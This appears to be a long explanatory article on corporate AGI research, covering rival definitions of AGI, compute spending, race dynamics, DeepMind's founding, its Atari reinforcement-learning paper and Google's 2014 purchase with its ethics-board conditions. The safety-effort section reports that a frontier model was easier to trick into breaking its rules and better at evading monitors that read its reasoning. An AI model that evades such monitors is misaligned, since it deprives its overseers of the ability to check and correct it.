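# Corporate AI research programmes and the race toward general intelligence: DeepMind and its rivals

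## What a corporate programme for general intelligence is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Since DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, a few firms have declared that they aim to build it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and now runs it as Google DeepMind. Its main rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Meta, which owns Facebook. A corporate programme for general intelligence consists of the researchers and computing power a company devotes to building AGI, the money that pays for both, and the rules about who may redirect or stop the work.

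The people who run these programmes often describe what they are building as dangerous, which is unusual in industrial research. In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Its three directors listed several concerns, including losing control of future systems that improve themselves, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

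### Two definitions of AGI

The companies define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind defines it as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

Suppose a company built a system that kept accounts, wrote software, drafted contracts and handled customers better than the people who do those jobs now, but had never produced an original scientific idea. If such jobs made up most of what the economy pays for, the system would count as AGI for OpenAI. It would fail Google DeepMind's test, because one missing ability is enough to fail it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the technology publication Big Technology that a system would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with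 general relativity, and not just solve a hard equation.

In 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder and one of the first people to use the term AGI, thought the claim premature. Google's definition of AGI is stricter than OpenAI's, but Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on Legg's interview with the Financial Times.

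Some later evidence favours Legg. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Astra's successor, on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small research group is a poor sample of the whole economy, but this is the kind of test OpenAI's definition requires.

The choice of definition matters in practice because OpenAI attached a promise to it. In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with good values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Legg's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028 is close to that threshold, although it concerns a weaker kind of AGI and no particular project. Whether OpenAI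 ever has to keep its promise therefore depends a good deal on who decides what counts as AGI. OpenAI's emphasis has since shifted, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which reports that the principles its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 deal less with a future AGI and more with present-day questions of power.

### Why the work moved into large companies

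The main reason is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Training means running enormous quantities of text and other data through a model on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusting the model a little each time. Over the 2010s and 2020s developers found that more compute, used well, gave better models, so the cost of building frontier models, the most capable of their time, kept rising. Companies that build these models are called frontier developers. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

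Few organisations can pay such sums before the income arrives. Google and Meta earn most of their income from advertising, much of it in Google's case alongside search results, while Amazon and Microsoft have large cloud businesses, which rent out computers. Profits from these businesses can fund a research programme through years of losses. The four companies together put more than $1.1 trillion into AI infrastructure between 2023 and June 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported in The Insider's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft и Meta с 2023 года вложили в ИИ-инфраструктуру*. They expect to spend $745 billion in 2026 as a whole, and *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives the same figure. These totals overstate research spending, because much of the money goes on data centres that serve cloud customers. Those customers also reduce the risk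 of the investment, since a company whose model disappoints can rent the machines to somebody else. A start-up that has signed a contract for the same machines does not have this protection.

Researchers are the other scarce input. Only a small number of people have helped train a frontier model, and they learned by doing it on equipment that no university could afford. They tend to go where chips are available. A company with both money and chips can hire them away from academia and smaller rivals, which forces the remaining competitors to pay more to keep their staff.

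Even the largest technology companies may soon be unable to fund their AI infrastructure from the cash their businesses bring in. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's comparison of infrastructure spending and operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Spending grows by about 70 per cent a year and cash flow by about 23 per cent, so the share of cash flow spent on infrastructure rises by about 38 per cent a year. At that rate, a company that starts by spending half its cash flow on infrastructure would be spending all of it in a little over two years. Epoch estimated that the group's spending would overtake its cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, but warned that this is a simple extrapolation and leaves out any new revenue that AI might bring. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by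 selling shares. In one quarter of 2026 the combined free cash flow of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta (what remains after running costs and investment) fell to $7 billion, the lowest in ten years.

The biggest companies do not necessarily build the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI began as small organisations and have overtaken most of the largest companies, but they needed access to a large company's money and computers to do so. There are several ways to arrange that access.

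### Four ways of organising the work

The simplest arrangement is an in-house division. The parent company hires the researchers, pays them out of its general budget and decides what they work on. Google Brain, set up in 2011, was one. A division's funding is fairly secure as long as the parent cares about the subject, but the division has no board of its own, and the parent decides whether to keep it. Google later combined Brain with DeepMind into what Google DeepMind describes as a single team.

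An acquired laboratory starts as a separate company, with founders who have their own ideas about what the work is for, before a parent company buys it outright. The founders have the most bargaining power at the sale, when they can ask for promises about location, military uses or oversight, as DeepMind's founders did in 2014. Afterwards the parent owns the shares, and the founders have to rely on contracts, goodwill and the threat to leave.

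When a large firm finances a start-up, it takes a stake and often supplies computing power as well, while the start-up keeps its own directors. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* notes that Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Google also sells access to Anthropic's Claude through its cloud service, so it earns money when customers choose a direct competitor of its own Gemini models. Microsoft has been in a similar position with OpenAI.

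The last type is the independent company, which sells shares to many investors, privately or on a stock exchange, so that no single technology firm dominates it. Its leaders have more freedom to set policy, but they need continued investment, and investors normally want returns. Some companies have tried to limit this pressure through their legal form. OpenAI for a time capped what its shareholders could earn, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap as a way to align its incentives with a good outcome. Another option is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.

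Companies can move between these categories or fit more than one. DeepMind was bought as a laboratory and became the core of an in-house division. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken a great deal of money from large technology firms while selling shares to other investors. For each company, the main question is who can overrule the researchers, and on what grounds.

### What "race" means, and who disputes the word

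Calling this a race implies that the developers have roughly the same goal and that each one's speed depends on what the others do. The second claim needs evidence, and the releases of November 2026 provide some. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models on the 10th, 12th and 18th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic cut its price per million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output. Eight days later OpenAI priced its top model at the same $8 and $40, a fifth less than its predecessor.

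Still, these dates do not prove that anyone hurried. Companies prepare releases weeks or months ahead, and matching prices are normal between close competitors. The dates and prices show rivalry, but not a race in which competition makes developers less cautious. In the worst kind of race, a race to the bottom, each developer reduces its safety effort because its rivals might, and all of them end up less safe than they would have liked.

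OpenAI's Charter warned in 2018 that the late stages of development could become a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports a more recent warning from Hassabis, made while he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind, that a "race-to-the-top dynamic" makes the risks worse. He meant the contest to have the most capable model, but others in the field use the phrase for the hope that developers will compete to be the safest.

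James Manyika, the Google executive in charge of research, technology and society, rejects the usual picture of a race between companies. "To me, the only race here is to get it right," he told TIME for its 2023 profile *James Manyika*, and he accepted that other companies would sometimes go faster. He was still using that line in 2026, for example in a Bloomberg interview reported in Free Press Journal's *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*.

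This statement describes what Google wants, and it could be sincere even if competition pushed the company the other way. Manyika's colleagues Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, researchers at Google DeepMind, take competitive pressure more seriously. In one of the new DeepMind Institute's first essays, they argued that it may weaken companies' reasons to keep a model's reasoning readable by humans, and that regulation could help. Their example was GPT-6 Astra, a competitor's product, so they were not neutral judges, and the institute publishes its essays with a note that they are not Google's official view. A better test of Manyika's position would be whether Google, when it has fallen behind and has a model nearly ready, spends as long on testing as it would have in the lead.

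In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lead, with Google a short way behind, and the order of the top two depends on the test. On the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's lead depends on running Fable at its most expensive setting. One setting down, the top models tie at 62, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on a different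 set of tasks, drawn from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they found it poor at software engineering. Meta is further back. Its Muse Ember model scores 36 on the Artificial Analysis index, though Meta built it for low cost and not to compete for the top place.

### Safety effort and what outsiders can see of it

Safety effort is the staff, compute, testing time and willingness to delay that a developer devotes to preventing harm from its models. It can be measured in absolute terms or against the growth of everything else. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI chose a relative standard, that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. This standard is hard to meet because a company whose compute spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's does, has to quadruple its safety compute each year just to keep safety's share constant, and a constant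 share does not guarantee equal progress.

Outsiders can only partly see how many people and how much compute a company devotes to safety. They can roughly count safety researchers from the names on papers, job advertisements and public resignations, but this misses people who work on safety part of the time, and companies differ over which jobs count as safety work. Compute for safety is harder to measure, because analysts can estimate a company's total spending, as You did for Anthropic, without learning how much of it went on safety.

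Testing time is the period between when a model is ready to test and when it is released to the public. Outsiders rarely know when that period began. Hassabis has proposed that American developers share each new model with a standards body 30 days before launch, which would let everyone know the minimum testing time.

Published reports contain the most detail. Developers usually release a model card or system card with each new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety test results. In the card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI reported that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and was the first model the company had released to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also reported that the new models had at first been easier than earlier ones to trick into breaking their rules, and that Astra was better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading monitors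 that read its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, acknowledged that OpenAI had been fairly frank, but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

A card like that lets outsiders judge the results but is a weak guide to how hard the company tried. A developer that tests thoroughly will find more problems and publish a more alarming document than one that tests little, so counting admitted faults would make the more thorough developer look worse.

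Outsiders can hardly tell a developer that held back a finished model for a month from one that finished a month late, unless the company announces the delay or an employee discloses it. This limits the use of delays as evidence, though they would seem to be the best evidence because the company gives something up by delaying.

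## How Google came to buy DeepMind, 2010 to 2014

### Three founders and their first investors

At 13, Demis Hassabis was the second-best chess player of his age in the world. As a teenager he wrote Theme Park, a best-selling computer game, and later ran his own games studio, Elixir, until he closed it in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where in 2009 he met Shane Legg, a New Zealander whose doctoral thesis was titled "Machine Super Intelligence". The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist. They founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010 and moved into the attic of a terraced house across the road from the university. Their mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

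Hassabis had set out the scientific plan three months earlier at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a long magazine article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, he proposed borrowing the brain's general methods, such as the way it seems to replay the day's experiences during sleep and draw general lessons from them. He rejected two established approaches. Some researchers had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, but he thought the mind too subtle for that. Others wanted to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to studying Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors.

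Legg brought the conviction that the project was dangerous. In a 2011 interview, where he already gave his 2028 estimate, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year or so of human-level AI, he guessed "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg justified helping to build human-level AI despite this belief by arguing that researchers had to understand such systems better before they could make them safe. They did not yet know how one would work, so any theory of safety would have little basis. But the research that makes safety work possible also brings the danger closer. Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he also feared that once large companies or governments took it seriously, some might panic in secret and start an arms race.

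Legg raised the subject with DeepMind job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people in the field then found it "completely bonkers", as he told TIME for a 2023 profile. His worry also helped DeepMind find money. According to the Millicosm blog's *Book Review* (2026), Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley investor who funded the conference.

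Thiel's concern was almost the opposite of Legg's. At the previous year's summit he had said that he feared a robot uprising less than he feared the new technology taking too long to arrive. Hassabis had about a minute to interest Thiel, who was also a serious chess player, and used it to talk about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him home the next day to hear his pitch for the company. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026) is the fullest history of DeepMind, told this story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. According to Mallaby, Thiel paid $2 million for half the company, a very low price that Hassabis accepted because nobody else would invest in a firm whose first product was more than a decade away.

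Hodson's figures are close to this. He reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel put in £1.4 million (about $2.2 million at the time), and that Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000 per cent when Google bought the company. On £1.4 million, that comes to roughly £70 million, less than a fifth of the price Google paid. If the percentage applies to Thiel's first investment, later investors had considerably diluted his half by the time of the sale.

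Those later investors included Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong venture firm, and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. Elon Musk, who had met Hassabis through Thiel, took a small stake. Mallaby recounts an early conversation between the two men. Musk called his plan to settle Mars the most important project in the world, because people could escape there if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a sufficiently capable AI would build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

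### The program that learned Atari games

In December 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that had learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. The method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that lead to more reward. Earlier programs of this kind relied on people to decide what in the picture mattered, for instance by separating the screen into one layer for each colour. DeepMind's program received only the raw picture, the score, a signal when the game ended and the set of possible joystick moves.

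The program first reduced each colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels to a grey square of 84 by 84. It then stacked the last four squares together, because a single still image does not show which way a ball is travelling.

The stack then went into a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. The first two layers scanned the picture for small patterns, the third combined these, and the last produced a number, written Q, for each move the game allowed (4 to 18, depending on the game). Q estimated how many points the program would collect from then on if it made that move and played as well as possible afterwards, with later points counting slightly less than immediate ones.

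The program usually chose the move with the highest Q, but sometimes it moved at random so that it would try things it otherwise wouldn't have. Every move was random at the start, and the share of random moves fell to one in ten over the first million frames.

Learning consisted of making the estimates agree with each other. After a move, the program knew how many points it had just won, $r$, and could see the new situation, $s'$. It could therefore compute an improved estimate of what the move had been worth:

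$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future, and the last term is the network's estimate for the best next move $a'$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the move won 1 point, and the network's estimate for the best next move is 10. Then $y$ is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the network had predicted 8 for the move, it was 2 too low, and the program adjusted the network slightly to shrink the error. If the move ended the game, $y$ was the points won. Over millions of repetitions, these adjustments pass credit back from the moment a point is scored to the earlier moves that made it possible.

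Earlier researchers had found that this procedure could become unstable when combined with a neural network, and most of the field had gone back to simpler methods. Mnih and colleagues kept it stable with experience replay. The program stored its last million frames of play and, at every step, learned from 32 moments drawn at random from that memory. Successive moments in a game are nearly identical, so learning from them in order teaches little. It also risks feedback, because a program that is mostly moving left sees mostly the left of the screen and so learns mostly about the left. Random draws from a long memory reduce both problems and let the program use each experience many times.

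Hodson notes that this replay resembles the sleeping brain as Hassabis described it in his 2010 talk. But Mnih and colleagues credit the technique to Long-Ji Lin's 1993 report on robot learning, so DeepMind got the idea at most partly from neuroscience.

The researchers used the same network design and settings for all seven games, with one exception. The program normally processed every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible because of the timing of their blinking, so the researchers had it process every third. They also counted every gain during training as +1 and every loss as −1, because some games award points in single digits and others in hundreds. As a result, the program could not distinguish large gains from small ones.

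The average scores were as follows. The third column shows the better of two earlier learning programs, both of which relied on hand-designed features. The human scores come from an expert player after about two hours' practice on each game.

| Game | Random moves | Better of two earlier programs | DeepMind's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
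| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the program scored more than five times as much as the expert. It won at Pong, which the expert narrowly lost, and scored about a quarter higher than the expert in the driving game Enduro. Mnih and colleagues described its Beam Rider play as close to human, though it averaged only 55 per cent of the expert's score. In the last three games it reached between 6 and 16 per cent. The researchers attributed this to the games needing a strategy that extends over a long time, whereas playing Pong and Breakout well largely means being in the right place when the ball arrives.

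DeepMind claimed to have beaten all previous methods on six of the seven games. The exception was Space Invaders, where a rival method that evolved a separate player for each game had a best score of 1,720, against 1,075 for DeepMind's best single game. But the rival method used a hand-built detector that located the objects on the screen.

Buyers were impressed that one program could learn many games. The learning procedure was general, but the researchers trained a fresh network for each game, so the network that had mastered Pong had learned nothing about Breakout. In his 2011 interview, Legg had said that human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and carry its understanding from one to another. By 2013 the researchers had made a start on the range of games but had not attempted to transfer understanding between them.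 Widening the range took years, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates success on 57 Atari games to 2020.

Still, it was a large step, because the system went directly from raw pixels to joystick actions with no human-designed stage in between. The textbook singles this out as the major achievement. For a company that wanted to apply AI to hundreds of different problems, a method that needed no redesign for each one was more useful than one that only played Pong better.

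### Why DeepMind was for sale

Google bought DeepMind shortly after the Atari demonstration, as MIT Technology Review's *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014) reported. But the demonstration cannot have started the talks, since Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating and the Atari paper appeared only in December.

Money was the more pressing reason. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his opinion, too mainstream. That same year, AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, was a breakthrough in image recognition, and large companies began to compete for the few people who understood the technique. DeepMind was hiring in that market with almost no revenue. Hassabis was spending about half his time trying to raise money in California, and hated it.

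Hodson, by contrast, writes that Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. Both versions could be true of 2013 if the cash was enough for a year or two and the worry was about what came after. DeepMind's later financial accounts make the games plan look inadequate. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, more than two-thirds of its purchase price, and few games studios earn enough to cover that. An independent DeepMind would presumably have grown more slowly, though, so its losses under Google do not prove that it could not have survived alone. The LessWrong reviewer thinks that independence was possible but hard, and cites OpenAI and Anthropic, which later raised enough money without selling themselves outright.

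### The rival bidders

Most of what is known about the bidding comes from Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis extensively and also spoke to collaborators, critics and rivals. The founders are the main witnesses to their own negotiation, and they come out of the story well. A reviewer in The Critic complains that the account is a hero's journey despite its doubts about Hassabis. Reports from 2014 can confirm who was bidding and the approximate price, but not what anyone said in private.

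Google's interest in DeepMind came from Larry Page, its co-founder and then chief executive, whose father was an academic who had worked on early AI. Page learned about DeepMind partly from Musk, who boasted to him about his investment in it. As Hassabis has since retold it, Page argued that building a company big enough to pay for AGI would take up the best years of Hassabis's career, and that if AGI was what he really wanted, he could use Google to get there. This was a good argument to make to Hassabis, who disliked fundraising, but it didn't address who would be in charge. *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M* (Gannes, 2014) reported at the time that Page had led the deal himself.

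To stop Google from hesitating, Hassabis brought in a second bidder. He went to dinner at the home of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who was enthusiastic about AI and wanted to buy DeepMind. An hour or so later Hassabis mentioned augmented reality, which overlays computer images on the physical world, and then 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about each. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than other fashionable technologies, and continued with Google.

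Facebook also tried to hire DeepMind's staff directly through Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and pioneer of neural networks whom it had recruited to lead its new AI laboratory. This threatened DeepMind because its value lay in a few dozen researchers. If enough of them had left, Facebook would have had the team without paying the shareholders, and other companies would have lowered their offers.

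According to Mallaby's book, Facebook offered more money than Google. Two other reports give this some independent support. On the day the sale became public, The Information reported that Google had beaten Facebook to the company. Three years later, Tallinn said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that, as far as he knew, Google's offer had not been the best in purely financial terms. As a shareholder he had reason to pay attention to the offers, but he said he had not been privy to the details.

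Musk also bid for DeepMind. Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power, and DeepMind would need a lot of it. Musk might also have struggled to raise the money once Thiel had lost interest. The LessWrong reviewer finds this part of Mallaby's account thin and notes that other sources disagree about whether Musk or Google offered DeepMind more autonomy. Musk took the refusal badly, and within two years he had helped found OpenAI.

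Google still had to check that DeepMind's technology was real. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, asked to look at the code, because people giving a demonstration can choose the games and the moment that make a program look good. From the code, he could tell whether DeepMind had a single learning procedure or several programs, each tuned by hand for its own game. He could also judge whether the people who wrote it could work alongside Google's engineers. Dean was satisfied and the purchase went ahead.

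### What Google paid

DeepMind had no sales or profits to value, so Google based its valuation on the company's 30 to 40 scientists, at about $10 million each, for a total of $300 million to $400 million. The founders asked for roughly twice as much, or $600 million to $800 million. According to Mallaby's book, the final price was $650 million, near the bottom of the founders' range and equal to between $16 million and $22 million per scientist.

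The first press reports gave much lower prices. Gannes broke the story on 26 January 2014 with a price of $400 million and described the deal as largely a purchase of talent. The Information reported more than $500 million the same day. Google confirmed the purchase but would not give a figure, and AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put the price at $400 million to $500 million. By December, MIT Technology Review gave a reported price of £400 million, or $650 million at the exchange rate at the time of the sale. Mallaby also gave £400 million when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, but converted it to $658 million. Hodson gives $600 million.

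The later figures agree quite well, and most of the difference between them comes from rounding and exchange rates. The early figure of $400 million may have been £400 million misreported in dollars. But $400 million was also the top of Google's starting valuation, so Gannes's sources may have been describing an earlier stage of the talks. No published evidence shows which explanation is correct.

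DeepMind was not a big purchase by Google's standards. In the same month, Google agreed to pay $3.2 billion, about five times as much, for Nest, a maker of smart home devices. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* counted DeepMind as Google's ninth robotics-related purchase in little more than a year. Few outsiders knew what DeepMind did. Its website had a single page, and Gannes listed Tallinn, an investor, as a founder.

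A price based on the number of researchers makes sense only if they stay. The founders and early employees received part of their compensation as an earn-out, a payment they could take with them only after some years at the company. In 2019 Hodson reported that they were just approaching that point, and he estimated Hassabis's stock at about £100 million. The earn-out gave the founders a strong reason to stay. Google also had a reason to keep them content, because the researchers it had paid for were more loyal to Hassabis than to their new owner.

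### The conditions of sale

Besides money, Hassabis demanded that DeepMind stay in London, that its technology not be used for military purposes, and that an ethics and safety board oversee how Google used it.

Staying in London was the easiest of DeepMind's conditions for Google to grant, since it cost little and helped keep the staff. Some people in British technology still regret the sale as the loss of a national champion. Mallaby thinks Britain gained from it, because Hassabis persuaded a Californian company to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London.

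The military condition was public by October 2014, when the BBC programme Newsnight showed a DeepMind video. A panellist's transcript, *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)*, records that the video covered the Atari games, the new ethics board and Google's agreement not to give DeepMind's software to the US military. Hassabis has since described a broader ban. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes him as saying the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Neither company has published the text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban covered every country's forces and every intelligence service, or how long it would last. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* noted that the pledge was gone by 2025.

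Accounts of the ethics and safety board differ more widely. The Information's first report described a board that would ensure the technology "isn't abused". Tallinn understood it as a neutral body that would oversee and consult on DeepMind's future work. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, which would give the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. The claim that the board would control the technology, rather than only advise on it, rests on this one anonymous source. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer his questions about the agreement.

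According to the LessWrong review, Suleyman was the keenest person at DeepMind to press Google for the board. Hassabis also cared about who would make the decisions, because he did not fully trust Google with such a powerful technology and doubted that so large an organisation would decide well or quickly.

Google's negotiator found these terms hard to accept. A company that buys another can normally use everything it acquires as it likes. Under these terms, Google would pay hundreds of millions of dollars and then give a board with outside members a say over the most valuable thing the purchase might produce. The ban on military work ruled out military customers for products that did not exist yet. The board's authority would also depend on the arrival of AGI, and the disputes of 2026 have shown that even the people building AGI cannot agree on how to recognise it.

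On the other hand, the conditions placed no immediate burden on Google. AGI seemed distant, and Google had no military contracts for DeepMind's software to lose. Google also faced a higher offer from a competitor. According to 9to5Google's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, Hassabis said he was setting up the board inside Google and acknowledged that the software was still playing Atari games. Tallinn believed the promise of the board was part of why DeepMind chose Google over the higher bid. If he was right, DeepMind's shareholders in effect paid for the board by giving up the difference between the two offers.

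Neither Google nor DeepMind announced the board when the sale went through. The public learned of it from the leak to The Information, and DeepMind refused for years to name its members. Outsiders therefore could not hold anyone to the agreement, and Google now owned DeepMind, the other company that had signed it.

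## DeepMind's attempt to gain independent oversight, 2015 to 2021

DeepMind's founders had a promise from Google but few ways to enforce it. For about six years they sought something firmer, first through the board they had bargained for and then through several plans for a separate company. They wanted oversight, so that people outside Google could stop a dangerous use of the technology, and independence, so that DeepMind could run its own affairs. These aims differ, since a laboratory that answers to nobody is independent but has no oversight.

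### The safety board that met at SpaceX

The ethics and safety board met in August 2015 at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk was still bitter that DeepMind had preferred Google's offer to his the year before, but he was one of the few rich and well-connected people who took the dangers of AI seriously. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by bringing the best developers into a single team, much like the Manhattan Project. Inviting possible rivals onto the board was consistent with that hope, because people with a say in DeepMind's plans would have less reason to start a competing project.

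Instead, Musk helped found OpenAI within four months, and Hoffman was among its backers. In Mallaby's account, the two men used what they had heard about DeepMind's plans to double-cross Hassabis, and Hassabis saw it the same way. It is hard to judge how much the meeting contributed, because Musk had reason enough to want an alternative to Google without it. He remained hostile, and in a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders, made public in a later lawsuit, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

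If Hodson's source was right about the 2014 agreement, the board was to control DeepMind's core AGI technology once it existed. It did not exist in 2015, so the members could only listen. They also had no obvious duty to avoid using what they heard to help a competitor. The directors of an ordinary company must by law avoid conflicts of interest, but outsiders on a board set up by private agreement are bound only by what they have signed. Nobody has published evidence that Musk or Hoffman signed anything that ruled out backing a rival.

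In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, The Guardian asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish anything about the board. He said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", that it was internal and discussed confidential matters, and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. He added that nothing major enough to announce had happened. This was the only on-the-record answer the newspaper got in three years of asking. By early 2017, DeepMind still would not confirm that the board had officially met.

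A DeepMind spokesperson told the newspaper that the company needed independent experts "from outside the field of AI", and that bringing them up to date would take a great deal of time. The SpaceX meeting suggests why a company might want such people. Anyone who already understood the technology well enough to oversee it was likely to have a stake in it, as an investor, a competitor or a possible founder of a competitor. People without a stake would have to learn about it from DeepMind, which would give the company a good deal of influence over what its overseers believed.

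Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, defended DeepMind's silence. He said the board dealt with long-term questions, so it mattered more to do it well than to do it quickly, and he could think of no other small group that had set up a mechanism to police its buyer. This is a fair point about a body meant for a technology that was years away, but it leaves open when the lack of a working board would count as a failure. Secrecy was also not the only option, since Lucid.AI, a small company in Texas, had a six-person ethics board whose membership was public.

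### Separate company, outside money

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new holding company, Alphabet, which could own other businesses alongside the search engine. Google's self-driving car project later became one of these businesses, Waymo, and Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one too.

The plan gave the new company a nine-member board, with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Under simple majority voting, DeepMind and Alphabet would each have needed the votes of at least two independents to win a dispute with the other, and the independents could not have acted alone. This arrangement was much stronger than the safety board because company directors normally approve budgets and can dismiss a chief executive.

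Its strength would still have depended on how directors were appointed and removed. If Alphabet had chosen the independent directors, it could have expected to win most of the votes. Under British company law, a majority shareholder can normally remove directors, so Alphabet could have replaced a board that opposed it unless the company's rules or a separate contract prevented it.

Alphabet's executives, including Ruth Porat, then its chief financial officer, rejected the proposal. They considered AI too strategic to let go, and they saw DeepMind as different from Waymo because Waymo would have its own passengers and business customers, while DeepMind's only customer was Google.

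Hassabis and his colleagues then planned to leave Google with $5 billion from outside investors. Mallaby told Axios in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Hoffman to pledge $1 billion of it, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to persuade Google to let them go. Hoffman is a surprising choice if he had double-crossed Hassabis in 2015. Perhaps Hassabis's quarrel was with Musk, or perhaps he was willing to forgive Hoffman because of the money.

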